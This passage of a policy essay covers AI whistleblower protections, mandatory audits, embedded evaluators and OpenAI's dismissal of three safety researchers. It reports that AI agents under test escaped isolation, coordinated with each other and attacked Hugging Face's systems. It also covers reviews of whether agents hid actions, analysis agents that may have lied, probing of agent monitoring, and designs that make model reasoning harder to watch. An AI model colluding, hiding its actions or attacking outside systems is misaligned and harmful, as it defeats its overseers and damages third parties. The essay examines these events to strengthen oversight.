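| Visas | Not mentioned | Withdrawing sponsorship in response to a report is retaliation |
| Penalties | None beyond compensation | Fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, and prison for individuals |
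| Going public | Unprotected | Protected if other channels fail or the danger is imminent |

The change to the danger standard matters most for someone in the engineer's position. Gitau and colleagues say that the phrase about a failure to respond has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and that courts would need years to settle what it means. Until then, an employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. They are right that the engineer would be better off without the phrase, because she would have less to prove, although her papers about the bonus would become background again.

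The next most important issue is whether the award counts equity. The median engineer at Anthropic reportedly earns about $557,000 a year, of which $240,000 to $312,000 is not equity. If such an engineer spent a year out of work and a court doubled only the non-equity pay, the award would be $480,000 to $624,000. With equity included, it would be about $1.1 million. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested, and note a recent ruling that stock options were not wages. They also doubt that an award of $600,000 would trouble a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

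The bill as introduced has no fine, so a company that dismisses a whistleblower would at worst pay double what it owes her, plus costs. A developer in a close race might accept that to keep a launch date. The proposed fines would change that calculation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 1% fine would be $200 million per violation.

Many researchers at frontier developers also depend on their employer for a visa. Losing the job can mean leaving the country, and a court order two years later doesn't undo that. Under the amendment, people who credibly show that retaliation has put their immigration status at risk could receive permission to work and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. It is also the amendment most likely to draw the bill into the separate and much more bitter argument about immigration.

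Gitau and colleagues want employees to be able to keep their jobs while a case continues, as in California. The proposed federal law may differ less from California's on this point than it appears to, because the aviation procedure already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement early in a case.

The proposed conditions for protecting public disclosure closely follow the EU's Directive, with an exception for classified information. This goes further than AIWI's own guide to whistleblowing law, which shares two authors with the proposals but doesn't recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States. A legislator who needed to make a concession would probably offer this amendment first.

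### Objections to the bill

The business groups that called SB 53's danger standard too subjective could say the same about the federal bill's "substantial and specific danger". That objection is weaker at the federal level because the law for civil servants has used almost the same words for three decades, as Gitau and colleagues note, and judges have applied them many times. The objection does hold for the phrase about an appropriate response, which is untested.

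A critic might also object to the bill's breadth. Its definition of AI includes any set of techniques designed to approximate a cognitive task, and its definition of an employer covers most of the economy. Paul's question about doctors shows how such breadth can frighten a legislator. But Kennedy's bill would have regulated how companies build their products, whereas Grassley's only bars them from punishing people for certain reports. A hospital that never retaliates would not have to change anything. And a senator who thinks Congress doesn't understand AI well enough to regulate it has a reason to want informed employees to write to Congress.

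Secrecy is a more serious problem. The bill protects disclosures to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but it doesn't say how their offices should store sensitive documents, such as one describing how a model failed a biological test. It protects only "lawful" acts, which should exclude leaks of classified material, but much dangerous technical information isn't classified. Creating a secure office to which members could refer reports would be better than removing Congress from the list of protected recipients, since only legislators can respond to a problem of competition across the industry.

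Finally, an employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might make a report to become harder to dismiss. The 90-day presumption would make this more tempting. But it is rebuttable, so an employer with records of poor performance from before the report could still win. The employee would also need a reasonable belief in the danger to qualify for protection. Some employers would nevertheless pay to settle weak claims, as they do under other employment laws.

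### If Congress overrides state law

Federal law can also take away protections that states provide, because when Congress legislates on a subject, it can forbid states to enforce their own laws on it. Lawyers call this preemption. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were discussing a bill on the dangers of AI models that would have preempted state laws on "certain risks", according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

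The draft would have allowed the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. The talks involved Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Senate Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, who also sponsors Grassley's bill.

SB 53's transparency chapter would be most vulnerable to such a law. If California could no longer require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, employees would have little basis for reporting a breach of one. The Labor Code protections might survive, because they govern how companies treat employees, not what their models may do. But SB 53 defines the danger that employees may report by the harm a model could cause, so a developer would argue that the federal law preempts the whole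 scheme. The outcome would depend on the exact wording, and the courts might take years to decide it.

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, is safer because it applies to every industry. It also covers breaches of federal law, so if Congress replaced California's rules with a federal duty to take reasonable steps, the engineer could report a breach of that duty and claim the section's protection.

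She might even do better than she does now. Her employer can currently satisfy a vaguely worded framework with six days of automated tests. It would find it harder to call six days reasonable if its own experts had planned for six weeks and only a rival's launch date had changed. The bonus letter would help show that the decision wasn't about safety. If Grassley's bill also passed, a breach of the new duty would count as an AI violation, and contractors and accountants could report it too.

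If a federal law stopped the states from acting, imposed only weak duties and included no protection for whistleblowers, Congress would have removed the only rules written for the engineer's situation without replacing them. The amendment to protect reports about state AI laws would then be of little use, because there might be few such laws left to break.

Donald Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI, saying that existing powers were adequate. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations had stalled by the end of the month, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

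### Thirty whistleblowers and a proposed office

Even if Grassley's bill became law, nobody would be required to act on the engineer's tests. The Labor Department would deal with her dismissal but not with the model. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a central, industry-wide office that would receive tips, investigate them and give people reasons to come forward. The office could also deal with smuggled AI chips or breaches of an international agreement.

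To find out what makes people report, they drew 30 cases at random from two lists of well-known whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia only for names and took the facts from interviews, newspapers and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the motives. They left a field blank where the evidence was unclear, so many of their results are ranges. For example, if 17 of the 30 people certainly suffered retaliation and the evidence on three more is unclear, the result is 57 to 67%.

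| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge as a motive | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | At least 83% |

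The figure for money is low partly because of a lack of opportunity, as only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker found just one person who might have acted for money alone, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. All four people who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it.

Fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% of the people who later reported, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. This doubt matters for the design of a whistleblower office, because protection from retaliation alone does nothing to encourage someone who expects officials to ignore her.

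In at least 80% of the cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing and had typically lasted about three years. At least two-thirds of the organisations had faced a whistleblower before. This fits a pattern in which some organisations keep producing wrongdoing, as one with bad incentives would. But most of these organisations had over 10,000 employees, and large organisations have more whistleblowers because of their size.

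Beri and Baker make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine.
2. Set fines high enough to cancel the expected gain from breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection when someone threatens violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
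7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips properly.
8. Publicise it through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust in it, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

On staffing, critics cite the SEC's programme, which received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. They say a team of 30 to 50 handles the tips, or 500 to 830 per staff member. An AI office would receive far fewer tips because the industry employs far fewer people, but each might take a specialist days to assess.

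### What a sample of known whistleblowers cannot show

The study includes only people who reported successfully, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. If 87% of them had moral motives, that doesn't show that moral motives make people report, because colleagues who stayed silent may have had the same motives. To learn why some people report and others don't, someone would have to compare people who knew about the same wrongdoing and made different choices. Beri and Baker looked for information on such colleagues, but it was too sparse to publish.

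The results are also skewed because the sample includes only notable whistleblowers. People who stay anonymous rarely become notable, so 13% is almost certainly too low an estimate of how many whistleblowers do so. The rate of retaliation may be too high, since a dismissal or a death threat is more newsworthy than a manager thanking an employee and fixing the problem. Three-quarters of the SEC's award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally, compared with half of this sample.

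Thirty cases is also a very small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate between about 39% and 73%. None of the 30 comes from an AI company, and the most common subjects were fraud and breaches of safety rules, where an investigator can compare the conduct with some standard.

Retaliation is common and people fear it, which is enough to support the recommendations on protection, anonymity and staffing, so the exact percentages matter little. The case for large rewards rests more on economic theory, experiments and the record of the SEC's programme than on the 30 cases.

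### Rewards when nobody has broken a rule

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects, and Beri and Baker suggest that an AI office might need to pay more because AI researchers have so much to lose. If California paid a whistleblower 30% of SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, she would receive $300,000, about a year's equity for a well-paid engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. A 30% award would match that amount only if the fine were about $6.7 million.

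For an incentive problem that breaks no rule, the fine is zero and so is the reward. Raising the percentage doesn't help.

Such a scheme could even discourage early reports. On the day the schedule changes, the engineer has nothing to report that could lead to a fine. If she waits until the company launches the model and publishes a misleading account of its tests, she may have a violation to report. If the model then causes serious harm, the fine may be larger. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI office could do the same, but it could hardly penalise her for not reporting a violation before it happened.

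One way round this is to stop making the reward depend on a fine in the same case. An office could put a share of every fine it collects into a fund, and pay fixed sums for information that leads a regulator to order more tests or a legislature to change the law. The engineer could then earn something for reporting lawful conduct. But the office would need to decide which reports had made a difference, and if several employees had noticed the same problem, many people could claim credit. The fund would also have no money until the office had collected a fine.

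False reports would also be harder to filter out. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely succeed, because an office can discard them. This works for fraud, where investigators can check the accounts. But a prediction that a bonus will lead to unsafe launches may stay unproven for years, and an office that paid for such predictions would receive many of them.

Lawmakers could take a simpler approach and turn some incentive problems into violations. They could forbid developers from paying launch bonuses to the people who decide whether a model is safe, or require developers to record and justify every cut to a planned test. An ordinary reward scheme would then work, because regulators could fine developers for breaking these rules and give whistleblowers a share of the fine. This approach can address pay and deadlines inside a company, but not the competition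 between companies that produces them.

A reward is already available when a company has defrauded the government. Under the False Claims Act, a person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, typically 15 to 25%. The Legal 500 suggests that the law could apply to companies that exaggerate what their AI does. The engineer might have a claim if her employer had sold the model to a federal agency under a contract that promised outside biological testing, then billed the agency without having the tests done.

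Some people worry that offering money would lead people who would have reported out of principle to weigh the financial gain instead. Beri and Baker find the experimental evidence on this mixed. They also cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, all of whom stood to gain financially from their lawsuits. The whistleblowers gave integrity, justice and altruism as their three main motives, which suggests that the prospect of money had not displaced these, though people tend to describe their own motives favorably. Half of them reported health problems caused by stress.

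The tenth recommendation would help the engineer more than the first. Before she wrote to her manager, an adviser could have told her how to word her objection so that the law was more likely to protect it. That advice would not depend on a fine or a finding that her employer had broken the law.

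## Outside evaluators and auditors as a route to regulators

The engineer in the invented example has papers about only one launch, so she can't tell from them whether six days of testing was an exception or whether the board knew about it. An outside evaluator with good access could find out by comparing the planned and actual test periods of the last five models, reading the record of each release decision, and separately asking managers in several teams why the date had moved. If each cut in testing followed a rival's announcement, the evaluator would have evidence of an incentive problem that no single employee could assemble.

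Few evaluators have had access like this. Most have tested models through an interface that the developer provides, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). These tests can show what a model can do, but not why the company stopped testing it. Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessments, in which evaluators have access close to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. Evaluators could then read incident reports, board minutes and records of release decisions. They could also interview staff, follow internal message channels and sit in on meetings, where they might notice decisions that don't follow the written process.

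METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways past the systems that monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and the company fixed one within a day, which is faster than any of the legal channels could work.

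Employees may tell an on-site evaluator about concerns they haven't raised with management. They may also censor themselves, or move sensitive conversations to a channel the evaluator can't see. They have some reason to be careful, because SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. If the engineer volunteered her two schedules to an evaluator, she might have no protection under that law. She would be safer if the evaluator asked for the schedules first, under an agreement in which the company had promised to supply such documents.

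### The review of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, under a contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

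OpenAI gave the evaluators about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The evaluators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI's dismissal in October of researchers who had worked with METR may have made such conversations harder. The evaluators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or collect data from the company's systems themselves.

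The evaluators therefore depended on OpenAI to choose the right records. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger one. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan of a single two-day visit, the published account would have rested on about a fifth as many transcripts.

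The three reviewers could not read everything in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that the agents made errors and that it can't rule out that they lied. An evaluator who has to examine a developer with that developer's own model is in an awkward position, but the reviewers could not have finished in time without AI help.

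METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. It depends on developers more for invitations than for money. METR says that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a report might discourage them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors admit this, but the same incentive must affect any evaluator that can get access only when the company agrees.

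OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. It agreed at the start that the reviewers could outline the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that wasn't already public. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. At the top of the public report, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but having the statement is better than having no information about what was removed.

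### What the reviewers could not examine

The agreement listed seven questions, all about the agents and their task: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

The agreement let the reviewers examine the agents' behaviour but excluded everything else, including management's decisions, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how its own investigation was going and whether its planned fixes would be enough.

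This matters because The New York Times described emails in which employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. Anyone interested in incentives would want to know whether the executives' response contributed to the attack, but the three outsiders with the best access had no mandate to ask. A regulator who reads their report will learn a lot about how the agents cooperated, but nothing about why OpenAI ran the tests with the monitoring it had.

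METR had itself published questions much like the first six as a model for such investigations, so the narrow scope was not simply an obstruction. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wanted investigators to look for root causes. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. But according to The Decoder's summary, the root causes METR had in mind were in how the model was trained, and the summary does not mention deadlines or pay either.

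A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI alone for the terms and suggested that the law should force companies to accept independent investigators after sufficiently serious incidents. Evaluators would then no longer need an invitation, but the law would still come too late for the engineer, because it would apply only after an incident and a shortened test is not one.

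### From the safety lead to the government

METR's account of the terms doesn't mention any right to take concerns to a regulator. Nor does its report on the pilot at Anthropic describe what would have happened if the company had refused to fix a weakness. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to settle this in advance, with three levels:

1. The evaluator reports to a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is formally accountable for the response.
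2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. In exceptional cases, the evaluator writes a largely unredacted report to a government body.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers adopt the first two levels now and add the third later. They warn that outside escalation "may be difficult to establish while embedded assessments remain voluntary", because a developer that fears a report to the government can refuse to let evaluators in. This concession is realistic, but it means that for now evaluators' findings would stay inside the company. They also acknowledge that the senior employee may have reasons to play down a finding, or may lack the power to act on it. The board is under the same pressure from rivals and investors as it was when the launch date moved.

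Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting the third level to cases such as possible violations of the law or imminent threats to safety. These closely resemble the violation standard and the danger standard, so an evaluator who confirmed the engineer's whole account might have no more right to go to the government than she does. Charnock and colleagues leave the exact thresholds open, so a developer and an evaluator could agree on a further trigger, such as the company cutting planned safety tests for two launches in a row.

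Incentives are also outside the minimum scope they recommend. That scope covers how a developer monitors its AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended. Governance appears only in an appendix of other possible uses. An evaluator working on site would presumably notice a launch bonus but might have no mandate to write about it.

One item in the appendix does bear on competition. Evaluators could check whether developers keep any future promises to limit the pace of development. A company willing to slow down if its rivals did would need a way to confirm that they had. Evaluators embedded at each company could confirm this, whereas an employee of one developer usually knows little about the others' schedules.

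### Keeping an evaluator independent

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay in place continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. They would let the developer redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and would have the evaluator say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. OpenAI had much broader power over the Hugging Face review, from which it could remove anything non-public.

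Even narrow redactions could hide an incentive problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers redact commercially sensitive information, security details, legally privileged material and other parties' secrets. A future launch date is commercially sensitive, and a company could say the same about its bonus scheme. An evaluator who concluded that the bonus had led to shorter tests might have to publish that conclusion without the evidence. In most cases, publishing these details after the launch would be a reasonable compromise, since few rivals could profit from an old schedule.

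Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on what they find. They could also wait before taking a job at the company they assessed or one of its competitors. Senior bank examiners in the United States face a one-year restriction of this kind. Rotating evaluators would keep them from becoming too friendly with the people they assess, but few organisations have enough qualified staff to do it.

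The comparison with banks and nuclear plants is limited, however, because an embedded evaluator at an AI developer doesn't work for a regulator. The evaluator works for a private organisation, under a contract that the developer helped to write. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two of its own resident inspectors at each plant, and they don't need permission to tell it what they saw.

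### Whether the law protects the evaluator

An evaluator who goes to a regulator could face a lawsuit for breach of contract. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue over testing and reporting within the agreed terms. They also want agreements to preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, make exceptions to confidentiality for such reports, and forbid retaliation by the developer or the evaluator's organisation.

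A contract can preserve only the rights that the law has created, and American law gives evaluators few. A provision on outside safety firms was removed from SB 53 before it passed. Gitau and colleagues point out that the proposed federal whistleblower law would usually not cover researchers at evaluation organisations either, because the organisation, not the researcher, has the agreement with the developer. Some of these agreements are unpaid partnerships.

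Such a researcher might discover that a developer had published only its favourable results, or had designed a test to make the model seem less capable than it was. The proposed amendment for people with access under a written agreement would protect the researcher for reporting either. Gitau and colleagues also propose letting the researcher go directly to a federal court where a complaint to the Labor Department didn't suit the case.

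Congress and the courts have closed similar gaps before. Since 2013, federal law has protected government contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. Closing the gaps in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took longer. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the Act's whistleblower provision, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the provision also protected contractors' employees. Evaluators of AI models could wait as long for a court to decide whether an ambiguous law covers them.

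Employment law may also fail to cover some forms of retaliation. OpenAI can't dismiss someone who works for METR, but it could decline to invite METR back. METR would lose its access, and its managers might then pressure the researcher who made the report. To address part of this problem, Gitau and colleagues would extend the ban on retaliation to any body that can influence the researcher's work through a written contract. They also suggest that the law protect organisations as well as individuals. It would still be hard to prove that a developer ended a voluntary arrangement as a punishment.

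Outside evaluators have better legal protection in Europe. The EU's Whistleblower Directive extends to contractors' staff, so it would probably protect an evaluator employed in Paris who reported a breach of the AI Act. But most of the organisations that have done outside evaluations are American.

Evaluators' records can also reach the authorities without a whistleblower. A US federal court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A court could make a similar order in litigation such as California's lawsuit against OpenAI. This possibility gives developers a reason to keep evaluators away from the records that would best reveal an incentive problem, such as board minutes.

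### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois has gone furthest towards removing the developer's choice about whether to be audited. Its governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with revenue above $500 million. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has a similar requirement.

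In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Law firms' summaries of the signed act match the Senate's version on the annual audit, the start date and the fines, though finer wording may have changed.

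The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The report must explain each material deviation and give the rationale for it. If the engineer's employer had promised outside biological testing in its framework and dropped it to beat a rival, an honest auditor would report that. The reason for the cut would then be on record, as it would in a framework review under the EU's Code of Practice, but in a document written by an outsider.

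Her employer promised only "testing", however, so an auditor might find no deviation. She has a better chance with another part of the report, a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to apply the framework. The manager's email to the engineer is relevant evidence of whether they do. A yearly audit can't restore the missing weeks of testing, but it could cover every launch in the year, and a test period that shrinks each time would be hard to miss.

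The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and security details. The act does not require the auditor to tell the state anything, and it allows the developer to impose confidentiality requirements.

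The auditor's staff don't clearly have whistleblower rights either. The act protects a "covered employee", which it defines as SB 53 does. The definition doesn't specify the employer, so someone who works for an auditor might claim to qualify. But the same section requires notices in workplaces the developer maintains, which suggests the drafters were thinking of the developer's own staff.

The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. If a redacted report mentions deviations, investigators could also use it to work out what to ask for. If the state obtains auditors' working papers, the act exempts them from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some.

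### California's bills and the White House Accord

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches. Neither passed that year, and neither appears to have become law since. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. It addressed auditors' honesty and competence, and would not have required them to report a developer's conduct to the state. The register could still have helped indirectly, because auditors who might lose business over a complaint would have had a reason not to ignore unsafe incentives such as launch bonuses.

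SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state authorise private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have volunteered for certification in return for some protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version required each private body to report to the Legislature and the Attorney General every year, mostly in combined figures, and to include the remedies it had demanded. The bill came closer than the other arrangements to creating a duty to tell a regulator. But developers could have chosen the least demanding certifier, so certifiers competing for their business would have had an incentive to lower their standards, much like the competitive incentive they were supposed to check.

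On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Published summaries don't mention anything requiring the auditor to inform the government.

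| Arrangement | Who has to accept an audit? | Must the auditor tell a regulator? | May the auditor do so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No, the developer sends a redacted copy | Not addressed, and the developer may require confidentiality |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | Nobody, as it would only register auditors | No | Depends on the contract |
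| California SB 813 (bill) | Developers that choose certification | Yes, in an annual report | Yes, within that report |
| White House Accord | The signatories, by their own promise | No known duty | Depends on the contract |

None of the four would clearly have allowed an auditor who found the engineer's two schedules to call the Attorney General that week. Illinois could fix this with a short amendment that lets auditors send the state an unredacted report when they believe a developer has ignored a serious finding. Because audits are mandatory there, developers could not respond by refusing them, so Charnock and colleagues' warning about voluntary arrangements would not apply.

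### What became of the pledges

In September 2026, a few weeks after the Hugging Face review, Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a team with ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk staff. Sam Altman then committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's commitment as ongoing. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no specific commitments.

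As Zvi Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's prospectus repeats the pledge, which gives the pledge some weight under securities law. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that a permanent team has started work, or to have published an agreement that settles who can redact a report and whether an evaluator may contact a regulator. Charnock and colleagues recommend quarterly public reports, and on that schedule a team that began in October would be due to publish its first in January 2027.

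## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October 2026. Evaluators who work inside a developer depend on its staff to tell them where to look, and Korbak had done this as the main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, while they say it punished them for pressing safety concerns and working with outsiders. Neither side has published the evidence needed to establish which account is correct.

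### What the three had argued for

Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. Wang was a co-author. People who read these notes can sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't do. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new architectures that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

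The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, argued in a draft that companies should avoid such designs. Balesni linked to the draft in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised them to talk.

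Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property. Korbak objected internally that METR would have too little access. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, so he and Korbak were in touch, partly through OpenAI's messaging system and partly on Signal, an encrypted app. Wang's main concern was that AI development was moving too fast.

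### The leak investigation

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies having given The Information anything confidential, and the three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

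OpenAI had good reasons to take a leak seriously. Rivals could copy a design they read about, which would bring on the race that both Pachocki and the researchers feared. Spying was also a concern. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

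### What each says OpenAI told them

All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Their accounts of what OpenAI told them differ.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and used "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
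| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and opened one sensitive email by mistake |

Wang says she told the executive about the email immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. She said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

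### The letter and the reply

The three wrote to OpenAI's board members and to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express. They published the letter on 8 October, but OpenAI had it by the 7th, when a research leader answered it in a memo to staff.

They made modest requests given the circumstances, asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly to outside safety experts. They also wanted it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces this passage.

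The researchers denied being the source for The Information's article and said they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that the contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They also described the investigation of the Hugging Face attack as unprecedented and said OpenAI was working out its internal policies as it went along.

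OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October in a note that The Indian Express (2026) prints in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They praised the three researchers' work, agreed that the whole industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. They would not discuss the details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

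OpenAI has not disclosed which information the three mishandled, who received it, which rule they broke, or whether it told them about the further breach of trust. The bodies the letter addressed have not publicly given their own views. A month earlier, Senator Blumenthal (2026) had asked OpenAI whether it had rejected any recommendation from its Safety and Security Committee. An answer would help show how much the committee could do in response to a letter like this one.

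### Whether the law protected what they told METR

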